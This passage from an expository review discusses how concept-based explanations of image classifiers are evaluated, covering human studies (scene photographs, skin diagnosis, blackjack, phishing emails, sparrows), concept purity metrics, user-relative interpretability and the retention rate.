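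A cap can therefore reveal a rotation when the concepts are fixed. Even without a cap, a fixed library with fewer vectors than dimensions might lose accuracy, because the rotation can move useful information outside the library's span. But in both cases the accuracy depends on where the information lies, not on what it means. In the example, the classifier would reach 100% accuracy before the rotation even if nobody could tell what any of the four units responded to.

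### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested whether people could use concepts to predict a network's answer. The network sorted photographs into 365 scene classes, and each explanation listed concepts with their weights for four of those classes. The researchers recruited 125 people through an online marketplace and gave each person ten photographs. Participants marked every listed concept as present or absent, and the interface added up the weights for each class. A comparison group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

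| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in a photograph that participants marked as present. For the groups with concepts, the prediction is the class with the highest total when totals are calculated from a participant's marks.

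Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs whose true concepts lead to the network's answer. Someone who marked every concept correctly would have predicted every answer, so the shortfall of more than 35 percentage points came entirely from marking errors. A concept list can therefore be enough for a computer with the right labels to predict the network's answer, yet be much less useful to a person looking at the photograph.

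The lead of about five points over example images is weak evidence that concepts help. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, and each group had only about 30 people if the groups were equal in size.

In a second task, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how often each matched the network. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32. This limit reflects what people preferred, since recognition was already worse by 16 concepts and the researchers didn't test it above 32. The sparsity ratios that leave 32 concepts or fewer cover only 0.7% of the range the IIS averages over for the 4,751 ImageNet phrases, and 22% for the 143 CIFAR-10 phrases.

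Reading finished concept scores is easier than the task in this experiment, because the network has already determined which concepts are present. But a reader who doesn't check the scores against the image can't notice when one is wrong.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared how well linear classifiers could detect concepts with how well a network could detect classes. They used average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a property above images without it, and adjusted it for how common the property is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On the bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

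For example, one method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, with "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%). If a network recognises bathrooms much more reliably than screen doors, it probably doesn't identify bathrooms by their screen doors. The score named "screen door" may instead reflect whatever the network uses to recognise bathrooms. Such a score would help a classifier retain accuracy but mislead the reader.

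The comparison for scenes is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the network had trained on the scene classes directly, while each concept got only a linear classifier and usually far fewer examples. These figures might therefore understate how easy some concepts are to learn.

The choice of example images also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts from each of two photograph collections. Each set of vectors detected the concepts well in its own collection, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular. Explanations of why the network labelled images as hockey arenas also differed, with "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" from one collection and "plaything" and "road" from the other.

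### Diagnosing skin and playing blackjack

A more practical test is whether people make better decisions when they can see a model's concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which a concept bottleneck model gave advice.

In one study, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions. The model was right about 70% of these images, and the participants were right 78.3% of the time. Those who edited the model's concepts did about as well (78.6%) as those who didn't (78.0%). Everyone could see the concepts, so the study can't show whether seeing them helped.

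In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. The researchers used an accurate model, which recommended the best move for 98.9% of test hands, and a weaker one, which did so for 81.3%. The concepts were facts such as the total value of the player's cards.

| Model | Players who saw only the advice | Players who also saw fixed concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
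| Weaker | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The percentages are the players' own accuracy. Concepts helped, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 13 people and the one-sided p-value was 0.042. Letting players edit the concepts did not help significantly more, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit them did.

People's corrections often made the concept values more accurate, but they tended to improve the model's answers only with the weaker blackjack model. Furby and colleagues infer that the models didn't weigh the concepts the way people expected. Such a mismatch can exist at any retention rate, because the decoder learns whatever weights work best.

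### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people identified two species of sparrow from features such as a striped chest. Each model used six concepts. Each participant judged ten items without feedback, and the model had classified eight of the ten correctly. The table shows how often participants were right.

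| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, showing people concepts significantly improved their accuracy over giving them no help, but not over showing them only the model's label. Someone who accepted every label would have been right 80% of the time, and even the best groups did only about three points better.

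The concepts did help people resist some of the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the label. People also changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where it is less clear whether a concept applies, they changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the correct ones.

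Participants classified 88% of the sparrows correctly when they edited at least one concept, and 79% when they edited none. With emails, editing made no difference. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow study, the accuracy of the group with editable concepts rose to 86%, just significantly higher than that of the label-only group (p = 0.049). The people who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues answer that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, but motivation could matter more in an unfamiliar task.

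The sparrow study also tested concepts under favourable conditions, because the researchers picked photographs that showed all six features. They conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively use them. A retention rate can't reflect any of this, because everyone within each study had the same model, and its retention rate would be the same whether people ignored, read or edited the concepts.

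### Measuring whether a score matches its name

Studies with people are slow, so researchers also compare concept scores with human labels. The simplest measure is concept accuracy, but it can miss leakage. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues call a concept score pure if it predicts the other concepts only as well as its own true label would. This definition allows for real relationships between concepts, such as webbed feet and a flat bill.

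To measure purity, they train a small neural network to predict each true concept j from each concept score i, and record its AUC in a table P. They make a second table, P*, by using the true labels of concept i instead of its scores. For k concepts, the oracle impurity score is

OIS = (2/k) ‖P − P*‖,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. Suppose stripes and grass are unrelated. True labels for stripes then predict grass with an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. If the "striped" score also reveals perfectly whether there is grass, that entry rises to 1. If nothing else differs, the OIS is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. A perfectly pure set of scores would get zero.

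The researchers tested the OIS on artificial scores for five related concepts. In the pure version, a present concept got a random score between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one got a random score between 0 and 0.05. In the impure version, the exact position within those ranges encoded the other four concepts. In both versions, each score predicts its own concept perfectly. The OIS was 0.047 for the pure scores and 0.226 for the impure ones, while several older measures barely changed. But the impure scores should have got about 0.75 if the small network had decoded everything, so a low OIS may mean only that the network failed to find the extra information.

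Another experiment used a model trained on images of simple shapes in which the background colour usually indicated the class. On similar images, it predicted the class more accurately than a model trained without this clue and recognised the concepts about equally well. On images without the clue, it still recognised the concepts but predicted the class poorly, even though the concepts determine the class. Its impurity was also higher.

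Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also compared ways of learning concepts, including the completeness-based method of Yeh and colleagues. The learned sets of concepts predicted the class about equally well but differed greatly in purity. Individual concepts from the completeness-based method didn't match the true ones well. These tests used artificial data with known concepts because measuring purity, like measuring leakage, requires true concept labels.

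Agreement with labels also needs checking against people's judgements. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) recommends validating automatic measures in large experiments with people before applying them to many networks. People's ratings of unit labels in Network Dissection are one such check.

### Understandable to whom

Whether people recognise a concept depends on who they are. The skin model that Furby and colleagues used had concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", which have precise meanings for a dermatologist but perhaps not for a blackjack player. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, therefore define interpretability relative to a user. If m is the model, h is the user's own way of reaching an answer, and τ translates the model's terms into the user's, then the model is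 interpretable to that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. In other words, translating the model's answer gives the same result as translating its input and working out the answer yourself.

Suppose a model classifies drawings of the digits 0 and 1. Its two inputs stand for "one" and "red", and an output of 1 stands for "even". Given (0, 0), it outputs 1. A user who reads the input as "not a one, not red" will conclude that the digit is 0 and therefore even, which matches the model's output. Someone who doesn't know what "even" means can't reach that conclusion, though the model is the same. If a user and the model agree on only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable to that user.

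Checking every input is usually impossible, since even 100 black-or-white pixels have about 10³⁰ combinations. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a shorter check requires both a smaller set of concepts that preserves the task information and a sound translation of those concepts. A translation is sound if the objects that fit a concept also fit its translated name. For example, "rubrum" is a sound Latin translation of "red", but "unum" ("one") isn't. A high retention rate is some evidence that the concepts preserve the task information, but not that the translation is sound.

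The definition has a weakness because it compares answers but not the reasons for them. Most people can recognise a zebra in a photograph, so they would agree with an accurate network about nearly every zebra without knowing how the network works. A stricter test would hide the photograph and give people only the concept scores.

### What a low score can show

Measuring the retention rate costs much less than any of these tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 on participants to study explanations of one network, and their results still had wide margins of error. Measuring retention requires only class labels and a few linear classifiers once the concept vectors exist, so Shen and colleagues could compare 14 networks using four libraries. Another group with the same networks, libraries and settings should get nearly the same numbers.

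A low rate also suggests a limit on what people can do with the concept scores. Someone who sees only those scores can't reliably classify images more accurately than the best possible decoder of them, however familiar the concepts are. The accuracy of a trained linear classifier only estimates this limit, because a different decoder might do better. But if training went well and a linear classifier is much more accurate with the raw representation than with the scores, the scores lack useful information, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use.

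The missing information may belong to a concept that nobody listed, or to a listed concept with a poor vector. Researchers can look for the missing concept or poor vector by measuring retention separately for each class. If most of the loss is among sparrows, for example, they could add phrases for the markings that distinguish sparrows and measure again. If these phrases improve retention more than the same number of random directions would, that suggests the original list lacked those markings.
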